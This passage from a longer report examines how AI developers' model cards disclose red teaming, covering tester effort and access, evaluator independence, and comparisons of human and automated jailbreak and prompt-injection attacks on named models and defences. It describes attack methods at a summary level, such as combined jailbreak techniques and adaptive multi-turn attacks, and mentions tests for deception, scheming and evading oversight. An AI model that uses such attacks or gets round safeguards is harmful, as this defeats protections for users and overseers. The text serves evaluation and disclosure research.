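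Effort also affects comparisons between models. Testers who spend 23 hours on a second model with only 10 such weaknesses will also find about 4. A card could truthfully call the two results similar, although the first model has twice as many weaknesses. In practice, some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, and *p* depends on the testers as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the effectiveness of red teaming depends on skill.

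The same reasoning applies when testers find nothing. In the example, they would miss a given weakness 67% of the time after 20 hours and 5% of the time after 150 hours. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how long people and software searched and what access they had, whereas a single success would prove that a jailbreak exists.

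### What the cards report

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind says that specialist teams outside the model development team did the red teaming and passed "high-level findings" to the model team. The model met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed. On the content policies overall, including child safety, it performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro. The card does not give the thresholds, the number of testers, the hours of testing or the number of failures.

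The child safety statement is the stronger of the two because a launch threshold implies that Google would have delayed a model that failed. But a pass could mean that the testers found nothing in months of work, or that they found several failures and the threshold allowed for them. "Similar" is harder to interpret without knowing whether both models faced the same testers for the same length of time. Its meaning also depends on how safe Gemini 3 Pro was, and Google had described that model's red teaming results only in comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

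Passing on only high-level findings may be deliberate. As with the hidden prompts in Google's assurance evaluations, the model team can't train against attacks it hasn't seen. But it also has less information when it tries to fix a problem.

Google used the same phrase about launch thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz says the wording doesn't reassure him. Outside testing gets more space in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). However, the report's assessment of loss-of-control thresholds has no section on outside tests, unlike its chapters on misuse. This gap is unfortunate because one of the thresholds Google thinks the model may be approaching concerns its ability to evade human oversight.

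Even so, Google discloses more about outside testing than it did in early 2025. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a critical account by the campaign group PauseAI, the first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) was naming Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the groups that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

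xAI gave unnamed outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 for two purposes: to red-team its refusals, and to look for deception and scheming. Neither set of findings appears in the card. The results that xAI does publish on refusals come from automated tests. The model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and 1% to 2% when xAI added jailbreak templates to the user's message. Each of these conversations lasted a single turn, so the figures don't show what happens when an attacker reads a refusal and tries again. The red teamers may well have found out.

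The findings might not apply to the released model. xAI could have fixed the weaknesses the testers found, or later training could have introduced new ones. SecureBio's results show that a model's behaviour can change a lot within two weeks.

The GPT-6 Astra card names OpenAI's outside testers and gives their work separate sections. AISI's alignment tests take up about two pages, and Apollo Research's have a shorter section. AISI also tested whether people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning. The card reports Gray Swan's prompt injection result as the attackers' chance of success within 15 attempts, so the figure accounts for effort. Gray Swan could calculate this because it reused a fixed set of past attacks.

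In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says external testing produced findings "consistent with" its own conclusion that the model is far from replacing the company's research staff. Google used the same phrase about the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can tell from the phrase that the testers didn't contradict the company, but not whether they had enough time and access to do so.

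Some of the most detailed information comes from testers' own publications. The table compares two cards with SecureBio's account of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Grok 4.20 card | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testers** | Specialist teams outside the model team | Unnamed outside evaluators | SecureBio, including its virology experts |
| **Version** | Not stated | An early version | Initial and updated pre-release versions |
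| **Safeguards during the test** | Not stated | Not stated | On, partly off, and off |
| **Period** | Not stated | Not stated | 26 October to 13 November 2026 |
| **Findings** | Met child safety thresholds; otherwise similar to Gemini 3 Pro | None reported | With classifiers off, refusals in one test rose from 2.1% to 100% after a fix |

SecureBio covered one subject, while the Gemini card has to cover all of them, so Google couldn't reasonably give every policy this much space. But the information in the first four rows would take only a sentence or two in either card.

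### What a reader would need to know

Several groups have proposed standards for reporting AI tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Their framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Its questions include what the test was meant to measure, how the testers scored answers, whether the model might have recognised the test, and what changed during the test.

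Reuel and colleagues compare their proposal with earlier ones, including Audit Cards and STREAM. They class both as reporting frameworks with partial coverage, and neither provides a format for records of individual test runs or benchmark information. They also built software that fills in their cards from public sources, because people rarely complete new forms by hand.

When they applied it to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. An outside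 test can therefore produce a different score even when the benchmark has a fixed set of questions.

The missing settings include how random the model's answers are and the prompt template. These matter less for human red teaming, because restoring them would not let anyone repeat a red teamer's week of work. Readers need to know more about the conditions under which red teamers worked. Several evaluation organisations have adopted the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. SecureBio checks its own assessment against this standard.

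Taken together, these standards and the example of effort suggest what a reader would need in order to weigh Google's paragraph on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- how many people tested the model, what they specialised in and how many hours they spent
- which version they tested, through what interface and with which safeguards
- which policies and languages they covered
- how they rated severity, and where the launch threshold lay
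- how many failures they found at each level of severity, in this model and in Gemini 3 Pro
- which failures Google fixed, and whether anyone tested them again
- who wrote the conclusion, and whether the testers could dispute it

### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some findings. A published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and possibly afterwards if other models share the weakness. In child safety work, the model's harmful answers may be illegal to publish. Naming individual testers could expose them to harassment, or to approaches from people who want their knowledge of weapons.

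Outside testers also want to keep their prompts out of training data, so in the arrangement the Future of Life Institute describes, the developer did not log or keep the testers' inputs or the model's outputs, except where the testers agreed to share them. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should remain confidential. It suggests that auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

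None of this justifies leaving out the number of testers, their hours, the version or the state of the safeguards. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "12 specialists spent 400 hours on child safety, with product filters off." Counts of failures by subject are a harder case because attackers could use them to find a weak area, but a developer could publish them by severity alone, or wait until it has fixed the failures. Similarly, SecureBio disclosed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help with evading DNA screening, but only after OpenAI had supplied an updated version, and its public summary doesn't explain how to evade the screening.

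Publishing the launch threshold probably wouldn't help attackers either, though Google might find it embarrassing to say that a model can fail a certain number of child safety tests and still be released. Outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is strict enough unless they know what it is.

Naming outside organisations also usually seems safe, since Google and OpenAI already name some of theirs, though groups that handle classified information may be exceptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that when a card omits the names, readers can't ask the testers for more detail and other developers can't find and hire them.

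### Evaluators' access and independence

Outside evaluators often complain that they have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it had about three working weeks from first access to final report, but received the updated versions only a week before delivering the report.

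Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar imbalance as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and a few had early or privileged access. Developers usually granted this greater access under confidential contracts and could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published. Evaluators rarely got to reassess a system after the developer updated it, so their findings could soon be out of date.

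An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have ties to them that limit its independence. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their models. It acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees.

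Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have worked together at some point. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take the ties into account. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, which neither company's press release addressed. The evaluators may see much more than SecureBio could in four days, but their employer has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

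Government testers avoid some of these conflicts, but they too need the developer's permission. The UK's AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had left the institute out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that AISI reportedly wouldn't get early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna either. Politico's sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US authorities test the models first.

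AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. A card may therefore lack findings from AISI for political reasons that have little to do with how risky the developer thinks the model is.

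## Do human testers find failures that automated tests miss?

Human testers often find failures that a fixed set of test prompts misses. It is less clear whether they still find failures that automated red teaming misses, because software can now also adapt its attacks to a model's answers. On at least one task, prompt injection, OpenAI's newest attacker model has found more failures than people did.

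### What expert guidance added in FAR.AI's test

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, published a comparison of random and expert-chosen attacks on four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software randomly assembled 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. One experienced red teamer specified another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

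The software ran both sets on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept only those that worked on at least half. After a second round on 24 new requests, it ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

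| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

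The expert-guided set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's contribution. An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The red teamer specified the attacks in advance, and software ran and scored them without adapting them to the models' answers, so this was not manual red teaming. The test measures how much one person's knowledge improves the choice of prompts. Another expert might have done better or worse, and the same expert might have found more by talking to the models.

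The expert mostly found more ways to exploit weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Expert-guided attacks tended to work more often where random attacks did, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. The design made this likely, since both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques and the expert couldn't add new ones. A developer could have learned from the random search which domain was weakest, but its figure of 1.8% for Gemini would have badly misled them about how easily a skilled attacker could get through the safeguards.

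The counts may also be too low. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automated graders had missed about a quarter of the real successes, and about a third in biology. An attack that worked on every biology request could therefore have scored below 75%.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that simple attacks rarely work on these models. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, probably fewer than 0.3% of all combinations do. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is still 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the test as a floor and says that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

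A reader could not predict FAR.AI's result from Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reports almost no change in the violation rate on text prompts. The two findings are compatible because Google compared two models on its own prompts, while FAR.AI looked for ways around one model's safeguards. A model can have a low violation rate on ordinary prompts and still be vulnerable to hundreds of different attacks.

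*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that measures a system's safety on standard prompts and then again under attack, using the same criteria. A model card that reported both figures would show how much the model's safety drops under attack.

### People against fixed and single-turn attacks

Some of the strongest results for human testers come from 2024, when automated attackers were much weaker. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers attack four defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people had 30 minutes each to get an answer, so each defence faced at most 360 hours of red teaming. Reviewers checked the successful attempts.

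Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. The human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six attacks combined. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

The comparison favoured people because they could continue a conversation over several turns, whereas each automated attack had only one. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn, so some or all of their advantage could have come from the extra turns. In another way the comparison favoured software, since two of the automated attacks could use the models' internals. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

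The reversed ranking of two defences, Cygnet and RR, is harder to explain away. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the red teamers broke Cygnet more often. Someone choosing between the two on their automated scores would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether human testers' advantage comes from being human or from being able to adapt. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using software that revised its attacks based on the results. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, often after testing against fixed sets of known attacks.

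They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios they used for this comparison, people succeeded on every one and a fixed attack succeeded on none. For two defences against prompt injection, the results of all three methods are available:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive automated search | People in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Success rate as low as 1% | Success rate above 95% | 265 successful attacks |
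| Prompt Sandwiching | Success rate as low as 1% | Success rate above 95% | 178 successful attacks |

People and adaptive software both got past defences that had looked almost perfect in a static test. This is strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks, but much weaker evidence that people find failures that automated red teaming can't. The human result also combines the efforts of hundreds of participants, so a developer's team of ten might not do as well. Even so, Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that human red teamers remained the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence.

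### Coverage and repetition

Software's clearest advantage over human testers is that it can keep trying. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Its 30 challenges include making a chatbot reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

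Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a manual session of average length would succeed about 8% of the time and an automated one about 99% of the time. One automated session on Crucible succeeded only on its 614th attempt.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because users chose how to work, and more skilled or determined users may have been more likely to write a program. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer the method from users' behaviour. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a person who gave up quickly would count as manual. This would make manual work look less successful even if the two methods were equally good.

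Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising ideas and software explore variations on them, but their figures don't clearly support this. Users who combined automated and manual sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. This may be because people tended to switch methods when a challenge proved difficult, which would make the combination look less effective than it is.

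Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the manual successes probably include more easy challenges.

Software can also cover far more subjects. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and at a minute each, 200,000 prompts would take one person more than 3,300 hours. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a thorough automated assessment of a single model, Meta's open-weight Llama Scout, that produced 674 attacks, of which 85% succeeded. Three of the search methods reached their goals in 96% to 100% of cases, but needed between 8.6 and 25.4 attempts per goal on average. The number of attempts is useful because it shows that one method needed about three times as many as another for a similar result.

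A larger test doesn't necessarily cover every group of users. All the red teamers that Li and colleagues employed were native English speakers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that its developers neither trained nor tested specifically for languages other than English. Someone has to add each language to an automated test, though this may be cheaper than hiring people who speak it.

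A static evaluation also gives every version of a model the same prompts, so a developer can see whether a change in training made the answers worse. Red teamers and attacker models change their prompts as they go, which helps them find failures but makes it harder to compare versions.

### Adapting to the model's answers

Human red teamers used to have a large advantage over automated tests because they could read a refusal and work out what to try next. Current models can do this too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) tested an OpenAI model that attacked another model, either with independent attempts or with a sequence of attempts in which it could see the earlier results. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could see the earlier results, especially when it had many queries.

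Wallace and colleagues also compared models with human red teamers, using scenarios from a prompt injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack, and did better when it could first try attacks on the target. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained specifically as an attacker, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the humans, though its training included none of the competition's scenarios.

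This is the strongest evidence so far that software can replace human attackers on some tasks, though it has limits. OpenAI was testing its own attacker. GPT-Red may also have had an advantage over people using a chat window, because during training OpenAI often showed it the probability the target model assigned to each piece of its answer. Success at prompt injection is also relatively easy to check, since the target either carries out the hidden instruction or doesn't. It would be harder to train an attacker to find subtly bad advice about an eating disorder.

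OpenAI's success with automated attackers may make other testers more important for its own models. The company has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each new production model since GPT-5.2. This training should remove many of the failures these attackers can find, so a larger share of those that remain will be ones they miss. Testing the finished model with the same attacker would then make it look safer than it is.

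The GPT-6 Astra card is consistent with this. Prompt injections that Gray Swan had collected in public competitions succeeded more often than those in OpenAI's own tests, even after allowing for repeated attempts. But Gray Swan chose these attacks from many entries, so the difference may show the value of choosing strong attacks, whether people or automated tools wrote them.

### Unfamiliar ideas

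People have supplied most of the ideas that automated tests use. FAR.AI took its techniques mainly from published research, code repositories and online communities, and only a few from its own staff. Its software could find new combinations of these techniques but couldn't invent new ones.

Models can now devise some attacks themselves. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system in which one model proposes new kinds of attack. The best-known example in the paper succeeded 48% of the time, more often than several attacks written by people, including one that succeeded 40% of the time. OpenAI also says GPT-Red discovered new strategies.

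An attacker model may still repeat itself more than a group of people would. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attacks that succeed. After 12 rounds of training against a target that never changed, an attacker scored 0.496 on a measure of how much of its variety it had kept. The attacker scored 0.891 when the target was also learning to defend itself. A changing target delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

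Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. Attacks similar to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks similar to earlier failures, so training pushed the attacker towards what had already worked. Human red teamers also reuse successful tricks, but a developer can ask ten people with different backgrounds to work separately. The developer could get a similar effect from software by rewarding unusual attacks or training several attackers.

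OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training GPT-Red against a varied group of targets that were learning at the same time. Tava's results suggest that this should help, though they come from a different and probably much smaller system. The results also show why a high success rate is a poor measure of coverage. A developer learns less about the model from an attacker that succeeds 1,000 times by exploiting one weakness than from a person who finds five different weaknesses in a week.

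### Judging what is harmful

An automated attacker needs a way to detect when it has succeeded, which is hard to provide when few people can judge the answer. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used software to score its attacker's attempts. The paper says that human judges would have been preferable, but that for some goals only specialists could tell whether an answer was really harmful.

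FAR.AI had the same difficulty. Experts reviewed its more technical requests, and the chemistry and explosives experts partly disagreed about whether some were clearly harmful or could have a legitimate use. Red teamers without specialist knowledge of the subjects checked the graders. They could tell whether an answer gave specific instructions, but the test didn't establish whether the instructions were correct. Some of the 385 jailbreaks on Grok might therefore have produced detailed but incorrect instructions, although Timm and colleagues doubt that this would change how the models compare.

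Human testers can struggle to find failures when they lack expertise in the subject. Li and colleagues asked red teamers with no technical background in biosecurity to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it, and the testers struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues then removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours. The testers outperformed the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but did less well than on general harmful requests. SecureBio's use of trained virologists better shows what human testers can add.

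Frontier models may have enough knowledge of biology or chemistry to do part of this work, but their safety training can make them refuse. FAR.AI used open-weight models to rate how dangerous its test requests were because proprietary models often refused. A developer can avoid this problem by using an internal version that refuses less often, but an outside tester may not have access to one.

Automated attackers can also learn to satisfy the grader without causing the harm it is supposed to detect. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues used both ordinary code and language models to reject invalid attacks during training. Human checks are slower, but they don't have the same weaknesses as the grader.

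*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because red teaming has no standard definition of success. In the experiments above, researchers defined success in advance and compared how often each attacker achieved it. This leaves out failures that nobody has defined, such as a reply to a grieving user that breaks no rule but is cruel. A person reading the conversation might notice the cruelty, but a grader that only checks a written policy would probably pass the reply. Counts of successful attacks can't show how often human testers find such failures, or whether a strong model asked to look for anything troubling would find as many.

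## What is lost when a card refers the reader to an earlier card?

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. In ten fields of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This does no harm where the two models are the same, for example in the hardware Google trained them on. But two of the ten fields cover the model's limitations and risks, and findings about these in one model are only weak evidence about the next.

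### The ten fields

| Field | Can the earlier card's text carry over? |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, if Google kept the design |
| Hardware; software | Yes, and they have little bearing on safety |
| Training dataset; data processing | Partly, because a new version usually involves new training |
| Acceptable usage; safety policies | Yes, as long as the policies stay the same |
| Evaluation approach | The method can, if Google confirms that it used it again |
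| Known limitations; risks and mitigations | No, because they are findings about a particular model |

Google uses almost the same sentence in every field, referring the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card "for more information" about the subject. The sentence could mean that nothing has changed, that Google hasn't checked, or that the older card is useful background.

A reader who takes the reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card to mean "unchanged" will conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes hallucinates, is occasionally slow, and knows about events up to January 2025. Those conclusions are plausible, but the risks are harder to infer from the earlier card. Google DeepMind wrote in November that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have kept that improvement, lost it or added to it. It is also unclear whether the warning that Gemini 3 Pro may get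 worse in long conversations applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The link under "risks and mitigations" in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card leads only to the older findings on Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had evidence that the two models differ in ways that matter for risk. The card's frontier safety section reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger cyber capabilities and a higher average score on machine learning research tasks (1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro). The new model also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information on CBRN weapons as "occasionally actionable", and it called the new model's "highly accurate and actionable".

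For its evaluation approach, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card links to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which lists the types of test Google ran on the earlier model, including automated red teaming and a review before release. Google reports automated evaluations and human red teaming for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't mention automated red teaming or a review before release. It probably did both again, but readers can't confirm that from the earlier card, which describes work finished in November. Google also says it used "improved evaluations" for the new results, so its method had changed to some extent since the earlier card.

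When a card refers the reader to an earlier card for its training data, the reader can't see what made the new model better. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Google must have changed something to achieve this. Such changes often happen in the later stages of training, when developers also teach a model what to refuse.

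Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and summarises the results in a table. For "more details" it links to the frontier safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which can explain the methods but predates the results. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, calls the summary "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that may be at the frontier. For example, Google reports a score of 1.27 for machine learning research and says the model stayed below the alert threshold, but doesn't say what score would have reached it.

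### Models that differ more from the original

Gemini 3.1 Pro's card relies on the card of a similar model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) also refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for limitations and risks, but Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model for tasks such as translation and classification. Google says that Flash-Lite is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a good reason to think it less dangerous in the hands of someone building a weapon. But we should also expect a less capable model to make more mistakes in ordinary use, so the Gemini 3 Pro card probably understates Flash-Lite's limitations.

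The results for Flash-Lite suggest how large a small model's problems can be. Its violation rate on prompts with images was 21.7 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, so the grader must have flagged at least 21.7% of the older model's answers to those prompts. Customers would not have learned this from a card about a Pro model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the card for a model that holds spoken conversations, sets out the evaluation approach and safety policies in full instead of linking to them. The policies match those for Gemini 3 Pro, but the list of evaluations omits automated red teaming and has "human evaluations" by specialist teams in place of human red teaming. Google says the list is incomplete, so it may have done more. But a link to the Gemini 3 Pro card would have implied that Flash Live went through tests that Google doesn't claim to have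 run on it.

Google still refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for Flash Live's limitations and risks. Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, so its card does not cover problems specific to speech, such as mishearing a user. The possible decline in long conversations would also matter more in a model that people talk to continuously. Google publishes no content safety results for Flash Live that could show whether this decline occurs.

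The longest chain of references starts with Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a model that helps robots to understand their surroundings. For the model's limitations, it links to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which links to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which links to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. A robotics engineer who follows all three links learns that the model may hallucinate and may occasionally be slow or time out. A timeout that would be a nuisance in a chatbot could cause an injury if it happened while a robot arm was moving towards someone.

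Google handles the rules on use much better in the same card. It refers to the earlier card and adds what is different for robots: customers must not use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. It also says that the model complies with the content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash and made significant gains on tests of physical safety. An engineer can see which findings are new, even though the figures are in other documents.

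### Six cards to find one policy

Google's Flash cards continued to refer readers to earlier cards throughout 2026, and the references now form a chain. Someone who wants to know which safety policies apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash has to go from its card through those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to reach the six-line list in the Gemini 3 Pro card. In the four cards between, the policy field contains only another link.

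Google has started to restate some limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) has only a link in its limitations field. In July, Google DeepMind added a short paragraph before the link for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The paragraph mentions continuing work on jailbreak resistance, which the Gemini 3 Pro card had left out of its limitations. In September, Google DeepMind added that Gemini 3.8 Flash may use more tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) at high effort levels. Customers would not have found this useful warning in an older card.

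When a card restates a fact but keeps the link to an earlier card, the two can conflict. Google gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the links in the same field eventually lead to January 2025. In the next card, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind explains that the model has newer information in some domains, while in others its information may stop at January 2025. Since 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, the same is probably true of 3.6 Flash, but readers could infer this only once the later card was published.

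In the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, the risks field links to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, where the same field links to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash have no risks field, so Google no longer mentions a possible decline in long conversations. Readers cannot tell from the cards whether Google solved the problem or only removed the field.

### Links without versions

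None of these references gives a version or an exact date, so a reader gets whatever version of the older card is online that day. The Gemini 3 Pro card, for example, has changed. On 18 November 2025, someone saved a copy that Google DeepMind had put online before the release and then withdrawn. In that copy, Google DeepMind wrote that the model "did not near alert thresholds" for harmful manipulation. In a later version, it wrote that the model "does not reach" them, which is a weaker claim because a model can come near a threshold without reaching it.

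The later version also has a different description of the data Google used in the final stages of training, and three added sentences about the Deep Think mode. Both versions are dated November 2025. Google may have made some of the changes on the day of the release, but the added sentences compare the Deep Think results with an "original" assessment, which suggests that Google wrote them afterwards. A buyer who approved Gemini 3.1 Pro based on the linked card may not be able to find the text they relied on.

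Google used to date its model cards more exactly. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the day of its last update. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, still gives the day, along with a version number.

Readers can tell from a card's date that it has changed, but not what changed. Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", in the introduction to the April edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It updated the card and its date on 9 May and removed the promise from the introduction, a change that only readers who had kept the April edition could notice.

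### Text that goes stale

Copying text from an earlier card can also cause errors. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, the heading of the results table gives Gemini 3 Pro as the comparison, but the footnote on tone still refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tone score rose by 0.02 points, which is effectively no change if the comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro. If the footnote were right, and the two cards' tests were comparable, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lost nearly all of the 7.9 points that Gemini 3 Pro gained over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The heading is almost certainly right, because the same footnote appears in the Gemini 3 Pro card, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the correct comparison.

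Google corrected the footnote for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the footnotes for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are wrong again. They name Gemini 3 Flash, which was the right comparison in May. In the 3.8 Flash card, the field on acceptable usage is about Gemini 3.7 Flash. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), the field on training data refers to Gemini 3 Pro Image, which generates images.

Most of these slips are harmless because the reader can work out what Google meant, but one in the Flash-Lite card is harder to resolve. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 2.5 Flash-Lite, yet Google says that human red teamers found safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model. The same sentence appears in the card for Gemini 3 Flash, for which 2.5 Flash was the natural comparison. Either the red teamers did compare the small model with a larger one, or Google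 reused the sentence without changing the model's name. The card has no other red teaming results, so the reader can't tell which.

### The safety buffer

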